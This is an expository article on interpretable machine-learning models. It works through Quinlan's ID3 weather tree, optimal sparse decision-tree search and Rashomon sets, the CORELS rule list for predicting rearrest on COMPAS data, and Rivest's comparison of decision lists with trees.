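# Readable forms of machine-learning models: decision trees, rule lists and neural networks

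## Models, functions and the forms they are written in

A machine-learning model is a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A computer fits the procedure to examples, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes it by hand. A model might turn a patient's measurements into a diagnosis, or the first half of a sentence into a guess at the next word. Some models are written in a form that a person can read from top to bottom and work through with a pencil, while others consist of billions of numbers. Interpretability is the study of how models arrive at their outputs, and much of it consists of rewriting models from one form into another.

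The word "model" is used for several different things. Say a bank wants to predict whether loan applicants will repay, based on whether they have a steady income and whether they have a clean credit record. The bank first picks a *model family*, a general kind of model such as decision trees. (A decision tree is a sequence of questions about the input in which each answer determines either the next question or the prediction.) Training then selects a *trained model*, a member of that family that fits the bank's past loans. The trained model computes a *function*, which is the pairing of inputs with outputs. Two yes-or-no inputs have four possible combinations, so this function fits in a table of four rows. If the tree predicts repayment only when an applicant has both a steady income and a clean record, one row contains "yes" and three contain "no". The *representation* of the model is the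 form in which the function is written, such as a diagram, a list of rules, a set of matrices or a program.

One function usually has many representations, even within a single model family. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) starts with a case just like the bank's. One tree begins with income and the other with the credit record, and both approve the same people, but they behave differently when information is missing. If the income is missing and the credit record is bad, the income-first tree cannot get past its first question, while the other tree gives "no". Gini importance, a common score for how much each input contributes to a tree, also changes with the order of the questions, although the order is arbitrary.

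Different trees often compute the same function on real data too. McTavish and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,907 people released from prison, where the task is to predict rearrest within two years. They ran an algorithm that lists every tree whose score (error plus a fixed penalty for each leaf) is within a set margin of the best. It listed about 12,785 trees, which computed only about 2,135 different functions, so each function appeared as six different trees on average. On a dataset about who accepts shopping coupons, the ratio was twelve to one.

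At least for decision trees, a computer can quickly check whether two diagrams represent the same function. The procedure in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) pairs each path through one tree with each path through the other that ends in a different prediction, and checks whether any input could follow both. The trees represent the same function exactly when no such input exists, even if they look different.

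### Natural representations

Every family's training procedure delivers its models in some particular form, before anybody translates anything. Call this the family's natural representation.

| Family | Natural representation | How to get a prediction from it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | An equation with one weight per input | Multiply each input by its weight, add up, compare with a threshold |
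| Decision tree | A branching diagram | Follow one path from the top to a leaf |
| Rule list | Ordered if-then text with a default at the end | Read down to the first rule that applies |
| Nearest neighbours | The stored training examples and a measure of distance | Find the most similar examples and take their majority answer |
| Tree ensemble | A sum of many trees | Run every tree and add up the results |
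| Neural network | Arrays of weights and a wiring diagram | Do the arithmetic layer by layer |

*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) points out that the simplest rule lists, with one condition per rule, match what circuit designers call unate cascades and what modellers of biological systems call nested canalyzing functions. Researchers in the three fields arrived at them independently.

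How compact a function looks depends heavily on the form it is written in. For example, a linear model can test whether a point on a plane lies above the diagonal line y = x with one short expression, y − x > 0. An ordinary decision tree can only compare one input at a time with a fixed number, so it can only split the plane along horizontal and vertical lines. It therefore approximates the diagonal with a staircase, and the size of the tree limits the number of steps. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) concludes that the resulting if-then rules are no more informative to a human than the weights of a neural network would be. That seems a little harsh for two inputs, since anyone could plot the steps and see the diagonal, but it looks fair for twenty inputs, which can't be plotted that way.

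Turning a tree into rules is also easier than turning rules into a tree. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains that any tree becomes a set of rules if one reads off each path that ends in "yes", but a short set of rules may need a much larger tree. Suppose the bank approves an applicant if conditions A, B and C all hold, or if D, E and F all hold. These two rules contain six conditions. If a tree checks A, B and C first, an applicant can fail at any of the three, and after each failure the tree has to check D, E and F. It therefore needs three copies of the second rule and twelve questions in all.

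### What a network layer computes, and what training optimises

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and transforms it in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function to the total. A standard choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

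ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Take a unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1. On the inputs 3 and 4 the sum is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, and the unit's output is 1. On the inputs 1 and 4 the sum is 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, and the output is 0. For a whole layer the usual shorthand is

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the list of inputs, each row of the matrix W holds the weights of one unit, b holds the biases, and h is the list of outputs, which becomes the input to the next layer. The final layer often leaves out the ReLU.

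Without the ReLU, adding layers would not let a network compute any more functions. Two layers of plain weighted sums give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), another single layer of weighted sums. With ReLU in between, the layers can't be combined this way, and the network can compute nonlinear functions.

The weights come from training. Write θ for all the weights and biases together and f_θ for the function they define. Training starts from random values of θ and tries to make the average error on n examples small:

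L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the network's output on example i is from the right answer yᵢ. Gradient descent computes the direction in weight space in which L rises fastest, then takes a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this update, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) with step size η, many times.

L does not measure whether a person could understand θ. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the matrices but not the function. Doubling one ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). All these versions have the same error, so minimising error gives no reason to prefer a tidy one. Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights, which distinguishes some of the versions, but small weights are not necessarily readable. Lipton (2016) observes in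 *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the objective in most supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) is simply to minimise error. The tree-listing algorithm in the COMPAS experiment is a partial exception because its penalty per leaf directly favours short trees.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers of large networks design the training process but don't need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases they don't understand them.

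### Following a computation and knowing what it is about

Lipton's essay is still the usual starting point for saying what a readable model would be. He complains that people use "interpretable" as though everyone agreed on its meaning, and he splits the idea up. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed for a prediction. It has *decomposability* if each part of it, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive explanation of its own. His example is a tree node that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". (He adds algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution.)

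Simulatability depends mostly on size, which can mean the size of the whole model or the number of steps in one prediction. A full tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 leaves, yet any one prediction takes only twenty answers. A person can easily trace a single case but cannot survey the whole tree. Lipton concludes that no model family is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want simulatable trees therefore have to limit their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of the standard trees in its comparison of models.

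How much is "reasonable" remains open. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. Its survey asked people multiple-choice questions about the output of formulas and counted correct answers, while an earlier study asked people to estimate a linear model's output and recorded how far off they were. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

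The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's criteria as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. This is hard to reconcile with Lipton's own definitions, which rule out decomposability when inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Suppose a dataset's owner has replaced the real column names with V1, V2 and V3. A tree with three questions about those columns is simulatable, since a child could work through it, but it isn't decomposable, because nobody could tell what the questions are about. Lipton also warns that even a weight on a well-named input can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age as an input.

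A reader can follow a model's computation without knowing what its variables stand for. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction explicit using category theory, a mathematical language for processes and how they combine. In this scheme, a model has a structure, which is the diagram of boxes and wires, and a semantics, which is the concrete content of each box, such as numbers and functions. Somebody has to supply the interpretation separately. It maps variables to human concepts ("this variable is brightness") and their values to human descriptions ("0 is dark, 1 is bright"), and it may cover only some of the model. A small tree over named inputs takes almost no work to interpret, because every question in it is about something people already have a word for. In a neural network, the inputs and outputs usually have names,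 but the units in between may have no meaning that people can recognise.

Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated features, so a researcher cannot rely on giving each unit a single label. The same is true of larger components such as attention heads, which move information between words in a language model. Engineers chose how to divide the network into these components, and the computation it learns need not divide in the same way.

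### Fidelity and extraction

When a model's natural representation is no use to a reader, the remaining option is *extraction*, which means producing a second description of the function from the trained model, in a form meant for reading. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an "explanation" in this field is usually a separate model meant to replicate most of the original's behaviour, and she considers the word misleading. The *fidelity* of an extracted description is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the original.

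Suppose a network predicts whether each of ten loan applicants will repay, and a small tree extracted from it makes the same prediction for nine of them. The tree's fidelity to the network is 90%. Its accuracy is the share of its predictions that match what the applicants did. If the network was right about eight applicants, a tree with 90% fidelity could be right about seven or nine, depending on whether it differs from the network on a correct prediction or a mistaken one.

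A description with high fidelity can also be nearly useless. If a network approves 95 out of 100 applicants, the description "approve everybody" has a fidelity of 95% but leaves out which five the network rejects. Fidelity also depends on the choice of test inputs.

Some extractions are *exact conversions*, which rewrite the model by rules that preserve its function, so fidelity is guaranteed to be 100%. To convert a tree, McTavish and colleagues take every leaf that predicts "yes", write the path to it as a string of conditions joined by "and", join these strings by "or", and simplify the result with a standard method from logic. Both of the bank's trees become "steady income and clean record". McTavish and colleagues prove that two trees get equivalent formulas exactly when they compute the same function. The conversion removes the order of the questions, which is its purpose here. An exact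 conversion can still produce a long result, and simplifying a logical formula is a hard problem in general, though manageable here because the trees are small.

*Imitation* allows control over the tree's size but doesn't guarantee that the tree will match the network on every input. Someone runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a small tree to reproduce them. This requires no access to the weights, so it works even on a model that a company keeps secret. But the tree doesn't show what the network did on inputs where the two disagree.

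The remaining approach is *translation*, in which researchers try to turn the network's weights into a circuit (a small part of the network that suffices for one particular behaviour) or into a program. Sharkey and colleagues break this work down into splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses. Calling a description a translation is a stronger claim than calling it an imitation, because a translation must follow the same steps as the network. Matching outputs, even at 100%, can't show that it does, since the bank's two trees agree on every applicant but go through the questions in a different order. Researchers also need evidence from inside the network.

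## A decision tree grown from fourteen examples

In the 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which gave advice by applying rules gathered from interviews with specialists. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, wrote that interviewing typically produced a few rules per day, while a system for a complex task could need thousands. He preferred to collect examples with known answers and let a computer grow a decision tree from them. His small example dataset later became a textbook standard, and the tree grown from it is about as easy to read as a trained model can be.

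The examples are fourteen Saturday mornings. Four attributes (Quinlan's word for inputs) describe each morning, and a label records whether it was suitable for some activity. Quinlan never names the activity, but later authors made it tennis.

| Day | Outlook | Temperature | Humidity | Windy | Suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | hot | high | no | no |
| 2 | sunny | hot | high | yes | no |
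| 3 | overcast | hot | high | no | yes |
| 4 | rain | mild | high | no | yes |
| 5 | rain | cool | normal | no | yes |
| 6 | rain | cool | normal | yes | no |
| 7 | overcast | cool | normal | yes | yes |
| 8 | sunny | mild | high | no | no |
| 9 | sunny | cool | normal | no | yes |
| 10 | rain | mild | normal | no | yes |
| 11 | sunny | mild | normal | yes | yes |
| 12 | overcast | mild | high | yes | yes |
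| 13 | overcast | hot | normal | no | yes |
| 14 | rain | mild | high | yes | no |

### Choosing the questions

Quinlan's algorithm, ID3, starts by choosing the question at the top of the tree. A good question sorts the mornings into groups that are as uniform as possible. ID3 measures how mixed a group is by its entropy. If a share p of the group is suitable and a share q = 1 − p is not, the entropy is

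H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

This is 0 when all the mornings in the group have the same label, and 1 bit when the group splits evenly. Nine of the fourteen mornings are suitable and five are not, so at the start

H = −(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14) ≈ 0.940 bits

Now take outlook as the first question. Five mornings are sunny, of which two are suitable, and this group has an entropy of 0.971. Five are rainy, of which three are suitable, which also gives 0.971. All four overcast mornings are suitable, so their entropy is 0. The average, weighted by group size, is

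(5/14) × 0.971 + (4/14) × 0 + (5/14) × 0.971 ≈ 0.694 bits

The drop from 0.940 to 0.694 is the *information gain* of outlook, 0.246 bits. The other attributes have much smaller gains.

| First question | Suitable and unsuitable mornings in each group | Entropy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | sunny 2 and 3, overcast 4 and 0, rain 3 and 2 | 0.694 | 0.246 |
| Humidity | high 3 and 4, normal 6 and 1 | 0.788 | 0.151 |
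| Windy | yes 3 and 3, no 6 and 2 | 0.892 | 0.048 |
| Temperature | hot 2 and 2, mild 4 and 2, cool 3 and 1 | 0.911 | 0.029 |

(The gains are Quinlan's figures. Without rounding along the way, the top two are 0.247 and 0.152.)

So outlook goes at the top, and ID3 repeats the procedure inside each group. The overcast group needs no further question. Among the sunny mornings, humidity separates the labels perfectly, for a gain of 0.971, against 0.571 for temperature and 0.020 for wind. Among the rainy mornings, wind separates them perfectly. That leaves nothing to sort, and the finished tree has three questions and five leaves:

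```
outlook?
 ├─ sunny ───── humidity?
 │               ├─ high ───── unsuitable
 │               └─ normal ─── suitable
 ├─ overcast ── suitable
 └─ rain ────── windy?
                 ├─ yes ────── unsuitable
                 └─ no ─────── suitable
```

Suppose the next Saturday is rainy, hot and windy, with normal humidity. The first answer is "rain", which leads to the question about wind, and the answer "yes" leads to "unsuitable". Temperature and humidity do not affect the result. The table contains no hot rainy morning, so this prediction goes beyond the data. The four attributes allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 different mornings. The table contains 14 of them, and the tree also gives an answer for the other 22.

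Many other trees also fit all fourteen examples. Quinlan prefers simple ones because they are more likely to capture real structure, but ID3 isn't guaranteed to find the simplest. It is a greedy algorithm, which means it picks the question that looks best at each step and never revises that choice. Quinlan tested how well the trees generalise using 715 distinct descriptions of chess endgame positions, about 65% of them in one class. Trees grown from a random fifth of the descriptions classified over 84% of the rest correctly.

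The gain measure also favours attributes with many values, which is a known flaw. If the table had a column for the date, each date would form a group of one morning. The entropy after the split would be 0, so the date would get the largest possible gain and go at the top of the tree. The tree would be perfectly readable, but it couldn't be used to make a prediction for next Saturday because that date isn't in the table.

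### Why the weather tree can be read

Each question in the tree is about a single input with an ordinary name. Each morning follows one path of at most two questions, so the reader can ignore the rest of the diagram. The path also explains the prediction. The tree classifies Day 1 as unsuitable because it was sunny and humid, and it uses no other information about that day.

The leaves divide the 36 possible mornings without overlap. Twelve are overcast, and each of the other four leaves covers six. In symbols, the tree computes

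f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the set of inputs that end at leaf i, cᵢ is the prediction there, and I equals 1 if x lies in Rᵢ and 0 otherwise. Exactly one term of the sum is switched on for any input. This makes the tree easy to correct. If somebody decides that sunny, humid mornings are fine after all, they relabel one leaf, and they know that six predictions change and thirty stay as they were. In a linear model, changing the weight on humidity would shift the score of every humid morning, whatever the outlook.

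Linear models are also considered readable, and the philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks whether this is for the same reason as trees. He restricts the question to what he calls functional interpretability, which means understanding what a finished model outputs across all its inputs. He sets aside how training produced the model and whether it is right about the world. In his account, people understand a function to the degree that they can grasp it, for instance by predicting how a change in the input will change the output, or by picturing the function's overall shape.

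By this standard, people grasp a linear model through its formula. In f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ, raising X₁ by one unit always changes the output by w₁, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. In the weather tree, the effect of one input depends on the others. When the wind picks up, the prediction flips on a rainy morning but stays the same on a sunny or overcast one. A reader has to start at the top, see how the questions divide up the inputs, and then look up the prediction for each region. This works because the answers that lead to a region describe it briefly. An arbitrary set of boxes in the input space could be much harder to describe.

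Räz points out that the only functions in both families are constants, which give the same output for every input. Small trees are generally neither linear nor continuous, so no mathematical property of that kind can explain why both families are readable. He concludes that the two families represent different paradigms of interpretability. That seems right, and it means a model doesn't have to resemble a tree to be readable.

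*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) defines a model as interpretable if every decision has an explanation that uses at most k features, where k is a small fixed number. An explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever the values of the other features. The weather tree meets this criterion with k = 2. Any tree with at most k questions on each path meets it, because the answers along a path guarantee the prediction at its end.

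Few other common models pass this test. If a function reports whether an even number of its n yes-or-no inputs are "yes", every explanation of its output must include all the inputs, because changing any one of them reverses the output. Cooper and colleagues note that linear classifiers, rule lists, random forests (a kind of tree ensemble) and neural networks may all need explanations that grow with the number of inputs.

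Some functions that meet the criterion have no shallow tree. If five people vote yes or no and the majority wins, any three matching votes settle the result, so k = 3 is enough. But a tree checks the votes one at a time, and if the first four are yes, no, yes, no, it also needs the fifth. With 2k − 1 voters, k matching votes are always enough to explain the result, but any tree for the function has a path with 2k − 1 questions. Cooper and colleagues also prove that at most kᵏ short explanations, or 27 for k = 3, cover all the "yes" decisions, however many features the data has.

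### Large trees and superfluous questions

The weather tree is readable in a fairly strict sense. Someone who studied the diagram for an hour could then classify new mornings from memory, with only a pencil and blank paper, because three questions are easy to remember. They could not do this with a thousand questions. They might remember how ID3 works and regrow the tree from the data, but that would not make the tree readable. Someone who knows the training procedure could in principle retrain a neural network too, and nobody would call the network readable for that reason.

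Trees of this size are common in practice. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) grew trees on 80 public datasets with two programs. ITI had no fixed limit on depth, and they capped the other program, from the company Interpretable AI, at six questions per path. On a letter-recognition dataset, ITI's tree had 2,429 leaves and reached an accuracy of 68%, while the capped tree had 64 leaves and reached 58%. On a banking dataset, the capped tree was smaller (57 leaves against 734) and slightly more accurate (88% against 86%). The programs differ in more than the cap, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how limiting a tree to a readable size affects its accuracy depends a lot on the task.

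Räz therefore limits his claim to small trees. A tree that can grow without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, so it can imitate arbitrarily complicated functions. He thinks a tree gets less readable as it grows, with no particular size at which it stops being readable.

Even in a small tree, a path may contain questions that don't matter. Suppose a bank approves applicants who meet conditions A and B, or conditions C and D. One applicant meets A, C and D but not B. A tree that starts with A takes this applicant through all four questions, so the reason read from the path is "A, not B, C and D", although "C and D" is enough. Izza and colleagues call such a path redundant, meaning that some of its tests could be removed and the rest would still guarantee the prediction. Deleting a question from the tree wouldn't fix this, because every question is needed for other applicants. With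 more pairs of conditions, a path can include every feature in the data even though two are enough to guarantee the prediction.

The Interpretable AI program used the weather data to grow a different tree, in which the path for a humid, overcast morning tests both humidity and outlook. The humidity test is superfluous because all overcast mornings are suitable in that tree. Quinlan's own tree has no redundant paths, as one can check by dropping each condition in turn, but its paths don't show every reason. A morning with normal humidity and no wind is suitable in all three kinds of outlook, so those two conditions are a complete explanation, yet no path in the diagram contains both.

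On average across the datasets, 32.1% of the paths in the capped trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's trees were redundant, and in some trees the figure was above 85%. Izza and colleagues take this as evidence against the common belief that trees are inherently interpretable. Their conclusion depends partly on their definition, which equates interpretability with short explanations. A redundant path is still true and still guarantees the prediction. Their algorithm also removed the superfluous tests in well under a second per tree on average, so a program can show users the shorter reason next to the path.

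### One changed label

Quinlan considers what happens if someone mistakenly records day 3, an overcast morning, as unsuitable. The smallest tree that fits all fourteen labels then has twelve nodes instead of eight, counting both questions and leaves, because it has to fit a special case that isn't real.

ID3 would not even find that tree. The one wrong label among the fourteen lowers the gain of outlook from 0.247 to 0.060 and raises the gain of humidity from 0.152 to 0.258, so humidity replaces outlook as the first question. The resulting tree has at least fifteen nodes, nearly twice as many as the tree grown from the correct labels.

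Errors in the data can affect a tree's diagram more than its predictions. In another chess task, with 551 objects, Quinlan gave each label a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one. The trees he grew from this data had an error rate of only 2.6%. He also added a statistical test that stops ID3 from using an attribute without strong evidence that it is relevant.

Räz sets instability aside, arguing that it concerns the relation between the model and the world, and that a reader can understand a given tree without knowing how easily it might have come out differently. That is fair if the aim is only to understand the tree, but people often read a tree to learn about its subject. Someone might conclude from Quinlan's diagram that outlook matters most for Saturday mornings, when a single typing error would have reversed that result.

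### A tree over pixels

Suppose somebody trains a tree to recognise handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images and allows three questions per path. A typical question might be "Is the pixel in row 15, column 12 brighter than half intensity?" This tree has the same properties that made the weather tree readable. Each question names one input, the leaves don't overlap, and every decision can be explained with at most three features.

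The tree would not be very accurate, since it has at most eight leaves for ten digits and so can never predict at least two of them. The bigger problem is that its reasons mean little to people. "This is a 7 because one pixel is dark, another is bright and a third is dark" is a complete and correct account of what the model did, but it doesn't mention a stroke, a corner or anything else that people see in a 7. Shifting the digit two pixels to the right might change all three answers, though the image would look the same to a person. Like the tree over columns named V1, V2 and V3, the pixel tree is simulatable but hardly decomposable. A larger tree could be more accurate, but it would not be simulatable either.

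### Searching for the best small tree

If only small trees are readable, it makes sense to look for the best small tree directly, without relying on a greedy algorithm to stumble on it. Researchers usually do this by putting a price on leaves, as in the COMPAS experiment. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) and several related papers look for the tree t that minimises

(number of errors on the training data) + γ × (number of leaves)

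where γ says how many errors a leaf must save to be worth having. With γ = 1, the weather tree costs 5, since it has five leaves and no errors. A single leaf that always predicts "suitable" makes five errors and costs 6. With γ = 2 the costs are 10 and 7, and the single leaf wins.

Finding the minimum is hard because there are so many trees. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees for just 20 yes-or-no features and a depth of four questions. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) lists several exact methods, including integer programming and solvers for logical constraints. The fastest exact solvers store the best subtree for each subset of the data, so they don't solve it again when a different order of questions leads to the same subset. They also keep a lower and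 an upper bound on the best objective value each option can reach. If one first question gives at least 40 and another gives at most 35, the solver can discard the first.

Optimal trees are usually only slightly more accurate than greedy ones. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite earlier comparisons that found an average gap of 1 to 2 percentage points, and up to 10 points on some datasets. Greedy algorithms do worst when questions help only in combination. Suppose a light is on exactly when one of two switches is up and the other is down, and all four positions are equally common. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict the light, so each switch has a gain of zero and a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing either, even though a tree with two levels of questions would predict the light perfectly.

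Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree. Further down, few examples and few questions remain, and the greedy choice is usually close to the best one. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly over the first levels and assumes greedy choices below them. In their main experiments, the trees had at most five questions per path, and so at most 32 leaves, and SPLIT searched the top two levels in full. The trees were about as accurate and as small as those of exact solvers, and SPLIT was often more than 100 times faster. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, it took about ten seconds, while an exact solver took about a thousand. Babbar and colleagues count leaves because earlier studies with users found that trees with fewer leaves were easier to understand.

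Exact search doesn't remove instability. With γ = 1, an exact solver minimizes the number of errors plus the number of leaves. On the correct weather data, Quinlan's tree totals 5 and a tree that tests only humidity totals 6, from four errors and two leaves. With day 3 mislabeled, Quinlan's tree makes one error and totals 6, while the humidity tree makes three errors and totals 5, so an exact solver would also drop Quinlan's tree.

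On real data, a great many trees can lie this close together. Heile and colleagues built PRAXIS to list all these near-best trees, which they call the Rashomon set, faster than earlier algorithms could. PRAXIS is approximate, but on 22 datasets it recovered at least 98% of the set on average. For COMPAS, they allowed up to seven questions per path and penalized each leaf as much as about fifteen errors. In just over a second, PRAXIS found 11,777 trees whose total penalty for errors and leaves was within 1% of the best, though some of these will compute the same function. It found nearly 57 million trees for a dataset of 649 students, but exactly one for each of two other datasets, so the choice of tree isn't always arbitrary.

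Heile and colleagues see an opportunity when thousands of trees fit the data about equally well, because people can then choose one for other reasons, such as that it treats two groups more equally or avoids an input they distrust.

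## A rule list for predicting rearrest

Some courts in the United States use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company that sells it, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial, and argued that the score was biased against Black defendants. These records are the COMPAS dataset from the tree searches. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used them to find out whether a model short enough to read could predict as well as the secret one. "Rearrest" here means a new criminal charge. Their program, CORELS, found this list:

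1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

The list predicts rearrest for a woman of 22 with five prior offences. She isn't a man under 21 and has too many offences for the rule about people aged 21 and 22, but she meets the condition of having more than three. A man of 40 with three prior offences meets none of the conditions, so the list predicts no rearrest by default. One more offence would have changed his prediction. The list uses three facts about a person (age, sex and number of prior offences), while the COMPAS questionnaire has over 130 questions.

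Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and ran CORELS ten times, training on nine parts and testing on the tenth each time. On average, the lists predicted about 66.5% of the test cases correctly. COMPAS predicted about 66.0% correctly, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. Both figures varied by almost two points between test sets, so the half-point gap is not evidence that the lists are more accurate. Logistic regression (a linear model), random forests and six other methods did no better, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Always predicting "no" would be correct about 54% of the time. The lists were therefore about as accurate as COMPAS, but neither predicted rearrest well, as each was wrong for about one person in three.

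Angelino and colleagues also ran CORELS with race among the available inputs, and none of the optimal lists used it. But the lists still wrongly predicted rearrest much more often for Black people than for white people, as COMPAS did. One possible reason is that the rules depend on age and past offences, and the Black people in these records tended to be younger and had more past offences (4.4 on average, against 2.6). Nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS could trace its errors this way. Finding the disparity in the first place, though, required the records as well as the rules.

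### How CORELS finds the list

CORELS builds a rule list by selecting and ordering conditions from a fixed set. Angelino and colleagues generated about 122 conditions from six attributes, including age, sex and number of prior offences. Each condition has at most two parts, as in "male and aged 18 to 20". Each rule must predict the majority outcome among the training cases that reach it and meet its condition.

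CORELS looks for the list d with the smallest value of

R(d) = (share of training cases that d gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The tree searches penalized each leaf. Here the same penalty applies to each rule except the default. Angelino and colleagues set this penalty, λ, to 0.005. With about 6,200 training cases, a rule must therefore prevent about 31 errors to offset its penalty.

There are about 25 billion ways to pick and order five conditions out of 122. CORELS uses branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time. An unfinished list, without its default, is a *prefix*. Later rules can't change the predictions for people who already match a rule in the prefix, so the prefix's errors on them are permanent. Those errors, plus the penalty for the rules so far, give a lower bound on R for every list that starts with this prefix.

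Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, each rule adds as much to a list's total as five errors, and the best list so far has a total of 350. A prefix of two rules that misclassifies 341 people already has a total of 351, so CORELS drops it and every list that begins with it. A two-rule prefix that misclassifies 337 has a total of 347, so it could still beat the best list if the default makes almost no mistakes. But a third rule would bring the total to at least 352, so there is no point in extending it.

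Other bounds rule out more lists. A rule that correctly classifies fewer than about 31 people can't belong to an optimal list, because deleting it would reduce the penalty for length by more than it increased the penalty for errors. Two prefixes that contain the same conditions in different orders catch the same people, so CORELS extends only the more accurate one. Some people in the records are identical on every condition but had different outcomes. If ten people match and four of them faced a new charge, any list will be wrong about at least four of the ten. CORELS counts these unavoidable errors among the people a prefix hasn't caught yet and adds them to the prefix's lower bound.

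Angelino and colleagues switched these steps off one at a time, on the rearrest records and on records of New York police stops, where the task is to predict whether officers will find a weapon. The step that mattered most differed between the two datasets.

| Step switched off | Slowdown on the rearrest data | Slowdown on the police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of people per rule | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
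| Checking whether one more rule could pay off | 13.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Keeping only the best order of the same conditions | 8.4 times | more than 68 times |
| Counting unavoidable errors | more than 180 times | 3.8 times |

With every step switched on, CORELS checked about 28 million prefixes of the rearrest list in 36 seconds on a laptop. Angelino and colleagues estimate that a computer from 1984 would have needed two weeks. CORELS usually found the best list after about a second and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better. The proof, which Angelino and colleagues call a certificate of optimality, is complete when no prefixes remain to extend.

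The certificate proves only that no list built from these conditions has a lower total on these training cases with this penalty per rule. This is still useful, because a poor list from a greedy program could be due to either the data or the program, and with a certificate the program can be ruled out as the cause. The certificate doesn't cover other conditions, though. Angelino and colleagues chose the age brackets by hand, dividing ProPublica's "under 25" more finely, and other brackets could have produced a different list. The certificate also doesn't guarantee accuracy on new people. Angelino and colleagues add that their lists only predict and can't serve as policy, because they don't describe causes or account for some mistakes being worse than others.

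### Lists and trees

A rule list is a lopsided decision tree in which each question leads either to a prediction or to the next question. A single question may combine several conditions. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced lists of this kind and described them as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first.

He also compared them with trees. Say that all inputs are yes-or-no, that each rule in a list may have at most k conditions, and that a tree may ask at most k questions on each path. Rivest proved that every function computed by such a tree also has such a list, while some of the lists have no such tree. One direction is the familiar conversion: each path to a "yes" leaf becomes a rule with at most k conditions, and "no" is the default. To see why the reverse fails, take the list "if A then yes, else if B then yes, else if C then yes, else no".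 Each rule has one condition, but when A and B are both false the answer depends on C, so a tree needs a path with three questions. (Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, corrected a false claim in another of Rivest's proofs, but the result about trees doesn't rest on it.)

Rivest's main result was that, for a fixed k, a computer can efficiently find a list that fits every training example, if one exists. No such list exists for the rearrest records, because some people with identical recorded traits had different outcomes, so CORELS has to search for the best compromise.

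Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, conclude from Rivest's theorem that rule lists are more compact than decision trees and therefore more interpretable. This doesn't follow, because k limits the length of each rule but not the number of rules. For example, a tree that tests whether an odd number of three inputs are "yes" has seven questions. Rivest's conversion turns it into four rules with three conditions each, or twelve conditions in all.

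Lists do save space when there are several separate reasons for the same answer. The bank that approves applicants who meet conditions A and B, or conditions C and D, needs only two rules and a default:

```
if A and B, approve
else if C and D, approve
else reject
```

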